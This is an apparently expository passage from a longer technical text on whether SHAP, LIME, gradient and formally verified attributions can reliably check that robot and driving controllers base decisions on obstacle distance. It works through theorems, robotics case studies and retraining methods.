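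Tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions gives 0.5 and 0.5, which already reaches this limit. The limit applies to a dominance rule because the rule draws a conclusion from a list of attributions.

The proof constructs the pair by starting with any behaviour near the present reading and any number for the attribution. Because the attribution also depends on the controller's output at the baseline, changing the controller far from the present reading can make the attribution equal the chosen number without altering the behaviour nearby. Doing this for two opposite behaviours with the same number gives two controllers that the inspector cannot tell apart.

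Two conditions have to hold. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the range of readings in question, as a gap of 20 metres lies outside a range of 6 to 10. Second, the family of possible controllers must include the bent versions. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size do, but linear formulas don't, so an inspector who knew that the first vehicle used a weighted sum could recover the coefficient, 0.08, by dividing 0.96 by the 12-metre change.

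A reasonable objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a controller that eases off at 8 metres. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this and also looked at average cases. In a family of very simple one-input models, the sign of the attribution contradicted the model's slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and tested how well attribution methods showed whether the output would rise with a given input and whether it depended much on that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. None of the networks controlled a robot, so the results are a reason for caution about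 robot controllers but don't show how well the methods work on them.

In both controllers, distance accounts for 0.96 of the difference between this command and the command on an open road. That would be enough for a report on why the vehicle braked, so a defender of attributions can object that the inspector is asking the wrong question. But anyone who uses the rule as a safeguard wants to know what the vehicle will do when the gap is 7 metres, and the attribution doesn't show that.

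The theorem only partly applies to gradients because they don't use a baseline. For small enough changes, the inspector can use them to answer the question reliably. At 8 metres, for example, the gradient for distance is −0.08 in the original controller and +0.12 in the one that eases off. The brake cap, however, brings back the problem of zero gradients.

The simplest and most dependable alternative is to change the reading and run the controller again. At 7 metres, the original controller's braking rises from 1.61 to 1.69, while the second controller's falls to 1.49. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs such a test needs if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. In their example, the test looks for a 1% change in output when ten inputs vary by up to 5%. With about 20,000 runs, it catches over 90% of sensitive models and produces no false positives. For a single input,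 their formula gives a detection rate of 92% with five runs. A rule about obstacle distance mostly concerns a single input, so testing it takes few runs. The test's weakness is that the maximum rate of change is hard to establish for a large network.

### Irrelevant inputs that rank first

Shapley values can also give the most credit to an input that is irrelevant to the decision. Logicians define relevance using sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

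*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant input some credit, give a relevant one none, and rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), four inputs are each on or off, and the output is 1 only if input 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on.

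When all four inputs are off, the output is 0. Switching on input 1 alone would leave the output at 0, so input 1 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 0.1719, while the three relevant inputs get −0.1198 each. This happens because the calculation averages over situations in which some of the other inputs are on, and input 1 does matter in those situations. These values use the average over all sixteen combinations as the baseline, but a fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem. With all four inputs on as the baseline, input 1 gets 0.25 and the others get about −0.083.

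Marques-Silva and Huang then went through all 65,534 functions of four on-off inputs whose output isn't constant. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case, and in 1.9% an irrelevant input took first place outright. The shares are smaller for individual decisions, which are what a runtime monitor would check. Of about 1.05 million decisions, 10% had an irrelevant input above a relevant one and 0.16% had one in first place. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to functions with any number of on-off inputs, but the proof doesn't show how often the failure occurs with trained controllers.

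Taking signs into account partly solves this problem. The rule uses attributions for the action the controller chose, here 0, which flips every sign. Inputs 2, 3 and 4 then have positive values and input 1 a negative one, so a signed rule wouldn't put input 1 first. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because input 1 can neither secure the output nor change it, whatever its sign. They also found irrelevant inputs that outranked relevant ones of the same sign in 11.7% of the functions. They conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation.

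A Shapley value averages over many hypothetical situations, whereas relevance concerns what can guarantee or change one particular decision, so the two need not agree. It is a mistake to report the average as the cause of the robot's stop, and a dominance rule built on Shapley values comes close to doing this every time it runs.

### Proving which inputs decide

A rule's author could write it in terms of sufficient sets instead of attributions. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the decision. Take the capped braking formula, let the decision be "brake fully", and suppose that speed and bearing can fall to 0 and distance can rise to 20 metres. Holding only distance guarantees a command of at least 0.96, just short of full braking. Distance with speed guarantees 1.46 and distance with bearing guarantees 1.11, both of which the cap reduces to 1.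 Speed with bearing guarantees only 0.65. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore distance with speed and distance with bearing, and distance is in both.

This suggests two replacements for "distance has the largest attribution". The weaker one requires distance to belong to every minimal sufficient set. This means that a change in distance alone could change the decision, because if the other inputs were sufficient, some minimal set would leave distance out. The stronger one requires distance to be sufficient by itself, which is true in this formula for gaps up to 7.5 metres.

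A neural network has too many possible input readings to check one by one. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a solver, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. The procedure tests each input in turn. It lets that input, and all those already set aside, vary by up to a chosen amount ε while holding the rest fixed. If the solver proves that no such variation changes the decision, the procedure sets the input aside as irrelevant. Otherwise the input stays in the explanation, and the solver supplies an example of readings that would have changed the decision. The remaining inputs always form a sufficient set. None can be removed from it if the solver finishes every proof, but otherwise the set may be larger than necessary.

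The guarantee covers all of the infinitely many variations within ε, while LIME and SHAP rely on a sample. For comparison, Wu and colleagues tested Anchors, an older method that looks for a part of an image that is nearly sufficient to determine the model's answer. They pasted 1,000 other backgrounds around each of its explanations. The answer stayed the same with all 1,000 backgrounds for only 37 of 100 explanations for handwritten digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs.

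They also applied the method to a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The explanations included the painted lines, as expected, and also a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, because the absence of a line there is informative. Someone writing a dominance rule would probably have named only the lines.

Sufficient sets don't need a baseline, but they do need a value for ε, and that choice matters just as much. In the capped example, the vehicle brakes fully until the gap exceeds about 15.6 metres, which is 7.6 metres more than the present reading. Distance therefore counts as irrelevant if it may vary by 5 metres, because it can't change the decision, but it belongs to every sufficient set if it may vary by 8 metres. On one of the digit images, an ε of 1% made every pixel irrelevant.

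The 7.6 metres show how wrong the sensor could be before the vehicle stopped braking fully. An engineer can compare this figure with the sensor's known error, which isn't possible with an attribution of 0.96. *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2021) used a solver to find the smallest changes that would flip the output of a model that diagnoses breast tumours. For some measurements that LIME and SHAP ranked as highly important, a very small change could flip the diagnosis.

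A controller that releases the brake because an obstacle is close also satisfies the rule, since distance is in every sufficient set. Four sensors that back one another up still have to be grouped as one input, because changing only one of them doesn't alter the decision.

### What the proofs cost

Each solver query is an NP-complete problem for the usual kind of network, so no known method is fast in every case. VeriX runs one query per input. On a desktop workstation, it took an average of 175 seconds to explain a digit and 854 seconds to explain a traffic sign, compared with 8 or 9 seconds for LIME.

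Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cut this to between 28 and 371 seconds, depending on the network, by testing inputs in batches. They also found that wrong answers tend to have larger explanations. A classifier that combined explanation size with the network's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs.

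*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the exact proofs with quick, cautious estimates of how far the output can move. Its sets are still provably sufficient, though not always minimal. On four small image networks, it took 5 to 9 seconds per explanation, while the 2024 method took 14 to 185 seconds on the same computer. On a larger network with five convolutional layers, the exact method ran out of time or memory, but FAME finished in about 1,935 seconds on a data-centre processor and showed that 476 of the 1,024 pixels could vary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which explains a simplified network in a way that also holds for the original, still calls scalability "a major challenge".

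Many robot controllers are much smaller than image networks. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) explained an eight-input controller for an agent on a grid and a nine-input controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The TurtleBot's inputs include laser distance readings and the direction to the target. They explained whole sequences of decisions, using the fact that each step constrains the next, as a robot's position limits where it can be a moment later. For the grid agent, finding a minimal explanation of a run of up to 14 steps took about one second on average, compared with about 300 seconds when the whole run was treated as one large network. With the faster method, 99.7% of the runs finished within a limit of three hours per step. Finding the smallest possible explanation took 39 seconds with their best method.

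One of their examples resembles the warehouse robot that memorised its aisle. In an eight-step run, some of the agent's location inputs at the start and a single sensor at the sixth step, five readings in all, were enough to determine its whole path. Given those five, no other sensor reading could have changed the route. That may be harmless on a fixed grid, but an engineer would want to know if a warehouse robot behaved this way.

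A check that only concerns distance takes less computation than any of these explanations. It needs only one solver query, in which distance can vary and every other input is fixed, so for a controller with nine inputs it could be fast enough to run on thousands of logged decisions. On a moving vehicle it might still miss some deadlines, because a low average time doesn't guarantee that every answer arrives on time.

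An engineer can also use a solver to check the braking directly, without examining the reasons behind it. For the capped formula, a single proof shows that the vehicle brakes fully at every gap up to 7.5 metres, whatever its speed and bearing. The controller that eases off near obstacles fails the same test, and the solver returns a counterexample, such as a gap of 5 metres at walking pace. For a neural network, such a proof is usually harder than explaining one decision because it covers many situations at once, but the engineer has to do it only once, before the vehicle leaves the workshop.

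## What attributions show in trained robots and driving models

The mathematics shows that a dominance rule can go wrong, but not how well it works on trained controllers. Robotics researchers have computed attributions for wheeled robots, a robot arm and simulated cars. They weren't testing dominance rules, but their results show which inputs ranked highest, how stable the ranking was and how long it took to compute.

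### A wheeled robot and four columns

Remman and Lekkas studied the closest real case to the warehouse robot in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024). They trained a simulated TurtleBot3 to drive to a random goal inside a walled arena with four columns spaced evenly around the centre. The controller received 180 laser distance readings covering the full circle, plus the distance and direction to the goal, and set the robot's forward and turning speeds. They trained it only on this map, and the robot always started from the middle.

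The robot received a reward of 200 for reaching the goal, −200 for a collision, and at every other step a penalty that grew with its distance from the goal. As in the warehouse example, a robot that had memorised the map could earn the same reward as one that steered by the obstacles it sensed. After a million training steps, Remman and Lekkas computed SHAP values for both commands and coloured each laser point on a screen red if its reading raised the command and blue if it lowered it.

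Near the columns, the colours mostly made sense. When the goal lay beyond a gap between two columns, each column pushed the steering away from itself, and the robot drove between them. When the goal was behind the robot, a column straight ahead reduced the forward speed. An engineer who saw only these moments would probably have approved the controller.

The SHAP values for laser readings of the outer walls were harder to explain. They were noisy even when the robot was steering between the columns, and at the first step of every episode many SHAP values were large and apparently random. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the controller had memorised the arena and was using the walls to navigate it. If it used the laser to avoid obstacles, they would expect the closest obstacles to consistently have the largest SHAP values, which is close to a dominance rule. They also cite earlier research in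 which maze-solving agents overfitted even after training on a very large number of mazes.

Memorisation is plausible after training on a single map, but the attributions to the walls could have other causes. The robot had to avoid the walls too, and some goals lay close to them. The odd pattern at the first step would repeat with almost any controller, because the robot always started from the same place and so received much the same scan. The paper doesn't state the baseline, and if it came from recorded drives, a distant wall could receive attribution just because it was nearer or farther than usual.

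To make the display easier to read, Remman and Lekkas grouped neighbouring laser points with the DBSCAN clustering algorithm and showed each cluster's average SHAP value. The columns kept their colours, and the colouring of the walls became much smoother. They acknowledge that the simpler display could hide some of the complexity in the controller's decisions.

In a dominance rule, this averaging could hide the fault the rule is meant to catch. Suppose 40 beams hit a wall, half with an attribution of +0.05 and half with −0.05, while 10 beams hit a column and have −0.02 each. The wall's average is zero, so the column ranks first, even though the wall's beams contribute 1.0 in each direction and the column's contribute only 0.2 in total. Summing the values has the same problem, because positive and negative values still cancel.

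### Checks per second and checks in a row

The SHAP values could also change drastically from one time step to the next, and Remman and Lekkas left investigating the cause for future work. Such jumps could keep the monitor program given earlier from slowing the vehicle, because it does so only after three violations in a row and resets its count whenever a decision passes. If the ranking flipped at every step, the controller would violate the rule half the time without ever triggering the monitor.

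The time each explanation takes depends heavily on the software. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model because it only needs to run the model on altered inputs, produced 0.444 explanations per second for the TurtleBot3. Deep SHAP, which uses the internal structure of a neural network, produced 14.533. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would therefore travel 2.25 metres between checks with Kernel SHAP and about 7 centimetres with Deep SHAP.

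| | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | 0.07 s | 2.25 s |
| Distance between checks at 1 m/s | 7 cm | 2.25 m |
| Distance over three checks at 1 m/s | 21 cm | 6.8 m |
| Distance between checks at 10 m/s | 69 cm | 22.5 m |

Kernel SHAP is too slow for a monitor on a moving machine, except perhaps a very slow one. The software package that Remman and Lekkas adapted drives the TurtleBot3 at 0.15 metres per second, so the robot would travel 34 centimetres between checks. The delivery vehicle from the braking example, travelling at 10 metres per second, would hit the vehicle 8 metres ahead long before the second check. Deep SHAP is fast enough for many indoor robots, at least with a network as small as this one, whose layers have at most 256 units. A network that drives from camera images would need far more computing.

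### A laser robot trained with moving obstacles

Remman and Lekkas suggest varying the training environment to see whether the attributions shift towards nearby obstacles. In *Immersive Explainability*, De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) later trained a robot this way, with obstacles and goals in random positions, though their aim was to show people in virtual reality which objects influence a robot's driving. The controller received the shortest laser reading from each of 15 sectors, plus the position of the goal. The reward included a small penalty whenever an obstacle was closer than 40 centimetres.

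De Heuvel and colleagues then computed the gradient of the forward speed with respect to each input. Nearly all the laser gradients were zero or positive, so the robot tended to slow down as free space shrank. The gradients for the goal stayed closer to zero, so they conclude that the controller relies mainly on the laser. In one scene, the obstacle between the robot and its goal stood out strongly in the gradients. In another, where the obstacles were generally closer, the gradients were less concentrated in the goal's direction. The sectors behind the robot mattered less.

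This is much closer to what someone writing a dominance rule would want. It doesn't prove that moving the obstacles prevented memorisation, because the two robots also differed in their training algorithm, network, reward, laser inputs and attribution method. The conclusion about the goal also applies only to forward speed, since the robot could hardly reach random goals if its steering ignored them.

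To display the laser scores, de Heuvel and colleagues dropped the signs and rescaled the scores at each step so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. This works well for highlighting objects, but a rule should use the original scores. Gradients of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do gradients of 2, 1 and 0. After rescaling, some sector always appears to dominate, even if the controller hardly responds to any sector.

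The experiment also gives an idea of how well people can guess which obstacle matters to the robot. Anyone writing a dominance rule has to make a similar guess, without the highlighting. Twenty-four participants watched the robot and ranked five objects by their importance to it. Agreement between their rankings and the gradient scores, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.42 without the highlighting and 0.52 with it. If there are no ties, 0.42 means that people put about 71% of the pairs of objects in the same order as the gradients did. Participants said they had considered an object's size, how likely the robot was to hit it and its distance from the robot's path.

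### Which input leads on the road

In driving, the natural safety-critical input is the gap to the vehicle in front. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a car-following controller. The controller took five inputs, the gap and the forward and sideways speeds of both cars, and could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The reward favoured driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding collisions.

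For all three actions, Atakishiyev and colleagues name the car's own forward speed, its distance from the lead car and the lead car's forward speed as the most influential inputs. The sideways speeds had little effect. If that list is in order of importance, the car's own speed mattered more than distance even in decisions to slow down, and a rule requiring distance to dominate would reject the controller when applied to these averages.

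Failing a rule that distance must dominate wouldn't make a controller unsafe, since the textbook braking law fails it too. A good controller should also use the lead car's speed, because the gap closes at the difference between the two cars' speeds.

As with the pole-balancing agent, average attributions can't show whether the model follows the rule. Suppose a log holds 1,000 decisions. In the 100 with a short gap, distance gets 0.6 and speed gets 0.3. In the other 900, distance gets 0.1 and speed gets 0.4. The averages are 0.15 for distance and 0.39 for speed, even though distance leads in every decision to which the rule applies. If distance instead led on the open road but not near other cars, the average would wrongly suggest that the model follows the rule.

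Atakishiyev and colleagues also think the results suggest that the two sideways speeds could be removed from the inputs. A low average attribution is a weak reason to remove them, because the lead car's sideways speed is probably close to zero for most of a drive and becomes important in the second or two when that car changes lanes.

The leading input can change quickly during a single drive. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering found this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021), using a simulated car that had to save energy and obey randomly placed speed limits on a single-lane road. Its seven inputs were its speed, its last acceleration, the current limit, and the next two limits with the distances to them. At the 270-metre mark, shortly after the limit had risen to 33.3 metres per second, the current limit had an attribution of 1.45, on a command scale from −1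 to 1. The attribution for the car's own speed had a magnitude of 0.78. At around 300 metres, as the car approached a lower limit, the distance to that limit accounted for most of the reduction in the command.

Each of these inputs is a sensible one to dominate where it does, so a rule that required either one to dominate for the whole drive would reject good decisions. The condition for when the rule applies would have to distinguish between two situations about 30 metres apart.

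The two inputs about the limit after next got almost no credit, and Liessner and colleagues conclude that they seem less important to the agent. But on that test drive there was never a second change of limit within the car's 150-metre range, so one input stayed at its maximum and the other copied the next limit. An obstacle sensor would look equally unimportant in a log of drives on an empty road, so a log for testing a dominance rule has to contain obstacles.

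In traffic, it is unclear which vehicle's distance should dominate. Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2023) found in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* that the distance to the second-closest vehicle was usually the main influence on their agent's actions, followed by the distance to the third-closest. A rule requiring the distance to the closest vehicle to dominate would have rejected most of these decisions. Bellotti and colleagues regard this pattern as a strength because it means the agent anticipates traffic further ahead.

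The same habit may have kept the agent from overtaking the last two vehicles at the end of an episode, arguably because there were no others ahead of them to guide it. The attributions helped explain a failure that an observer could see, which is easier than predicting one.

Whether this agent passed would also depend on whether the rule used SHAP values or attention. Attention is a layer in some networks that computes a weight for each vehicle and passes on more information from vehicles with larger weights. Using these weights as attributions requires no extra computation. Bellotti and colleagues found that the agent's attention focused on its immediate surroundings, while the SHAP values showed that it based its decisions on a wider horizon. They attribute the difference to the network's later layers, which make the decision.

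*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) describes a driving agent with two sets of attention weights, called heads. One head encodes the positions of the neighbouring vehicles, and the other attends only to the vehicle in front. The agent would always pass a rule that examined only the second head, even though its actions also depended on the vehicles in the lane it was moving into, according to the study's causal analysis.

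### Two rankings for one robot arm

Distance is seldom independent of a robot's other inputs, and attribution methods can divide the credit between them differently. Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, trained a robot arm to move a lever to a chosen angle, first in simulation and then on a physical arm. The controller had 20 inputs. Only some of the SHAP values matched the researchers' expectations. The researchers suspected that the mismatches arose partly because the calculation assumes independent inputs, while an arm's joint angles largely determine how far its gripper is from the lever.

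Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, followed this up with a simpler controller. Its eight inputs were three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's present and target angles. For the same decisions on the real arm, they compared Shapley values based on marginal replacement, which draws hidden inputs from the whole record, with a causal kind, which uses

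$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

where *f* is the controller and *do* means that someone sets the inputs in *S* to their present values and lets the consequences follow. Setting the joint angles moves the gripper, so the distances change as well. Setting a distance doesn't change the joint angles. The analyst has to supply this order of cause and effect.

The two methods ranked the inputs differently, with the marginal method generally giving more credit to the distances and the causal method giving more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances received over half of the total marginal credit, in absolute value, for three of the four commands. A rule requiring distance to dominate would pass those three commands if it treated the two distances as a group. While the arm was grasping the lever, the causal method ranked the lever's angle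 lowest overall, which Remman and colleagues call curious because the arm needs information about the lever's position.

The delivery vehicle's braking formula shows how this could change whether a vehicle passes the rule. Its marginal values are 0.96 for distance and 0.25 for speed. Suppose the analyst puts speed before distance in the causal order, because a faster vehicle closes the gap, and assumes that a speed of 10 fully explains the fall in the gap from 20 to 8 metres. Speed then gets 1.21 when it comes first in the calculation (its own 0.25 plus 0.96 from the shorter gap) and 0.25 when it comes second. Its causal value is the average of the two, 0.73, and the value for distance drops to 0.48, so the vehicle fails the rule. If speed explains only half of the fall in the gap, the values are 0.49 for speed and 0.72 for distance, and the vehicle passes.

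Remman and colleagues argue that causal values match human intuition better because they include indirect effects. That is a good reason to use them to explain how the whole machine works. Marginal values are probably still better for a dominance rule, because they credit only the readings that the controller uses.

The causal order is also hard to get right. The software Remman and colleagues used required them to list the target angle as a possible cause of the other inputs, although it affects none of them, and to treat the joints as influencing the gripper's opening. In a moving vehicle, cause and effect form a loop, because speed changes the gap and the controller adjusts the speed in response.

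### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Developers retrain controllers regularly, and a new network can be as accurate as the old one while using its inputs differently. Machine-learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Rashomon in the Streets*, using models that interpret traffic scenes but don't drive. Each model had to identify, from five frames of a real driving video, which object had caused the car's action, such as a slow left turn. The inputs described the objects' positions and movements in coarse terms, such as "very close" or "far". People had marked the relevant objects in 2,131 scenes.

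Spieker and colleagues trained 100 tree-based models, which consider one object at a time, and all performed within 2% of one another. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene at once, and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. Within each type, the models differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers then used SHAP to rank 42 features for the tree models and 45 for the networks. They compared whole rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models produce the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

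| | Tree models | Graph networks |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 100 | 32 |
| Average W, all predictions | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Average W, correct predictions | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| W expected if all these models ranked at random | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The last row follows from the definition of W, whose expected value for *m* random rankings is 1/*m*. The average correlation between two models' rankings is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), or about 0.31 for the tree models and 0.04 for the graph networks. An engineer who knew how one graph network ranked the features could therefore predict almost nothing about how another ranked them.

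The networks' higher figure for correct predictions may not mean much, because it includes only the networks that were right about a given scene, and W tends to rise when there are fewer rankings to compare. Seven random rankings would also average 0.14. The highest W for correct network predictions was 1.00, which a scene with only one correct network would give automatically.

A dominance rule needs agreement only about first place, and at first sight the study is more encouraging there. Spieker and colleagues used another measure, Fleiss' kappa, to test whether the models chose the same top features, from the top one to the top 20. The tree models scored between 0.6 and 0.9. The networks did comparably well for the single top feature, but their agreement declined as the list grew. Kappa is

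$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two models that choose different top features out of 45 still agree that the other 43 are not on top, so *P*ₒ is high whatever they choose. Spieker and colleagues cite a version of kappa that sets *P*ₑ at one half. With that version, models that picked their top feature at random would score about 0.91. For the top 20 features, random picks would score about zero, so the tree models' agreement on longer lists is genuine. The simple share of models that put the same feature first would be a better test for a dominance rule.

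Models can produce different rankings without any of them being wrong. A car might stop both for a person on a crossing and for a ball rolling into the road. Spieker and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish equally good reasons from bad ones. Some of the disagreement across all predictions may also arise because the models picked different objects, so the attributions explain different choices.

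A pass applies only to the trained network that was tested, so a developer has to repeat the test after retraining. Because equally accurate controllers vary, a developer could also train 30 of them and keep the one in which distance dominates most reliably. That controller would have to pass again on new recordings, since the best of 30 scores is partly luck.

### Small changes in the readings

Rankings can also change while the network stays the same. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, call an explanation method robust if it gives consistent explanations for similar inputs. LIME isn't robust by this definition. It generates a new random set of altered inputs each time, so two explanations of the same decision can give an input different weights or even opposite signs. SHAP can vary with the sample it uses, correlations between inputs and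 shifts in the data. Vascotto and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of their experiments because of this instability. They tested three methods designed for neural networks, including integrated gradients, on eight tabular datasets, but didn't test plain gradients, the method de Heuvel and colleagues used.

Earlier researchers measured instability by how fast an explanation can change as the input changes:

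$$L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

In the braking formula, *L* is 0.08 per metre if only the distance changes. A sensor error of 10 centimetres therefore changes the attribution of distance by 0.008, too little to overcome its lead of 0.71. But *L* has no upper limit and depends on the units of the inputs, so it is hard to compare between methods or datasets. Vascotto and colleagues designed a score between 0 and 1 instead. They also combine several attribution methods into a single ranking of the inputs.

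The altered inputs have to be realistic. Adding random noise to each of the TurtleBot3's 180 beams separately would produce a jagged scan unlike any real room. Vascotto and colleagues generate altered cases that resemble the recorded data. For a robot, an engineer could use the scans recorded a few centimetres earlier and later on the same path, and count how often the verdict changes between neighbouring steps while the command stays almost the same. If the command also changes sharply, a new ranking may be correct.

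This count wouldn't show whether the instability comes from the explanation software or the controller, but explaining the same step twice would help to tell them apart. LIME gives different numbers the second time. Deep SHAP gives the same numbers if the baseline is fixed, so the jumps in the TurtleBot3 study probably came from the network or the scans. Averaging the attributions over several steps would smooth out the jumps but delay the alarm.

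### Checking an attribution against the controller

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a trained network, so Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two requirements for trusting an explanation: a single method should give consistent results in related cases, and different methods should agree with one another. The TurtleBot3's jumping values are a problem for the first requirement, and the robot arm's two rankings for the second. Schuster and Boge add that all the methods could agree and still be wrong. Agreement is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP and integrated gradients all depend on a baseline, so a bad baseline could distort all three in the same way.

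As with the braking formula, changing a reading and rerunning the controller gives better evidence than attributions do. With the TurtleBot3, engineers could add half a metre to the wall readings without changing the column readings. If the steering changed, that would show the controller was using the walls. They could then move the columns, let the robot drive and count the collisions. More collisions would show that the robot had learned the old layout. If collisions didn't rise, its use of the walls might be harmless.

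Remman and Lekkas report neither test, so the memorised map remains a hypothesis. The attributions did give them a reason to suspect it.

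## Training a controller to rely on the right input

If a controller brakes for the wrong reason, engineers can try to correct it by retraining it with a penalty that grows as more of its decision is attributed to the wrong inputs. If the robot learns its reward from examples, they can also test explanations of that reward before using it to train a controller.

### A penalty on the wrong inputs

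The penalty is a second term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term measures how poorly the controller performs its task. The second, weighted by λ, measures how far the controller's attributions are from what a person specified.

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes with force *aD* + *bP*. *D* is 1 when the range sensor detects the box, *P* is 1 when the robot is at the usual spot in the aisle, and both are otherwise 0. During training the two always change together, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 give perfect braking. Adding the penalty λ*b*² to the task term leaves one best solution, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the robot brakes just as well in training. Choosing λ is harder when the wrong input also carries useful information, because the penalty then reduces accuracy.

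Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the penalty

$$L_{\text{expl}}=\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

where *A* is 1 if a person has marked input *d* as irrelevant in example *n* and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability the model gives to each possible answer *k*. They considered demanding large gradients on the right inputs instead, which would be closer to a dominance rule. They decided against it because a model that is sure of its answer should have small gradients even for relevant inputs, and nobody knows in advance how large the others should be. For a robot already braking at full force, demanding a large gradient for distance would even discourage a correct emergency stop.

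One experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% on a test without patches. Penalising the network for relying on the patches fixed the problem. In another experiment, a network could sort coloured images by their corners or by their top row. It always learned the corner rule until a penalty on using the corners made it learn the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

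Ross and colleagues also trained models in sequence without marked examples, penalising each model for relying on the inputs that earlier ones had relied on. In the warehouse, this might produce two controllers that stop equally well, one relying on distance and the other on position. An engineer would then know that good performance on the training runs doesn't show which of the two inputs a controller relies on.

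A gradient penalty can miss an irrelevant input that dominates the decision. Suppose a robot adds 0.7 to its braking once it passes a certain mark in the aisle, and distance supplies only the other 0.3. Away from the mark, a small change in position doesn't change the braking, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, although position still determines most of the braking. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows that such penalties work only if training also keeps the model very smooth. It also examines an alternative, which is to vary the irrelevant inputs during training and require the same answer each time. This works well with a few irrelevant inputs and less well with many, and combining it with a penalty brought large gains on the digits with patches.

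The warehouse robot has only one suspect input, so its engineers would do better to shuffle the position readings or move the box between training runs. A penalty makes more sense for a car that learns from recorded drives, because its engineers can't rearrange the street and the misleading cue may be spread over thousands of pixels.

### Testing a learned reward

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein apply the check to the reward with a procedure called REVEALE. It starts from recorded drives that someone has ranked in pairs and searches for a reward that scores the better drive in each pair higher, though usually many rewards do so.

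One example is a car approaching a pedestrian who is walking two dogs. The driver stopped in every recorded drive. The reward is meant to be for stopping for pedestrians or dogs, but the recordings are equally consistent with a reward for stopping only for pedestrians, only for pedestrians with dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. A car that learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs might not stop for a dog on its own, and no recording shows that case.

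The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The software picks the most probable reward, given the ranked drives.
2. For each of a set of test situations taken from the recordings, it reports the reward and how much each feature contributed.
3. A tester accepts or rejects each explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct attributions or compares the explanation with one from another candidate reward and picks the better.
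5. The software discards the candidates that conflict with this feedback and starts again, until an explanation has passed in every test situation.

The update in the last step is

$$P(R\mid D,C)\propto P(C\mid R)\,P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

where *R* is a candidate reward, *D* the ranked drives and *C* the tester's feedback. *P*(*C*|*R*) is zero for any reward whose explanations conflict with the feedback. If the reward is a neural network, a penalty of the form *L*<sub>task</sub> + λ*L*<sub>expl</sub> replaces this strict exclusion.

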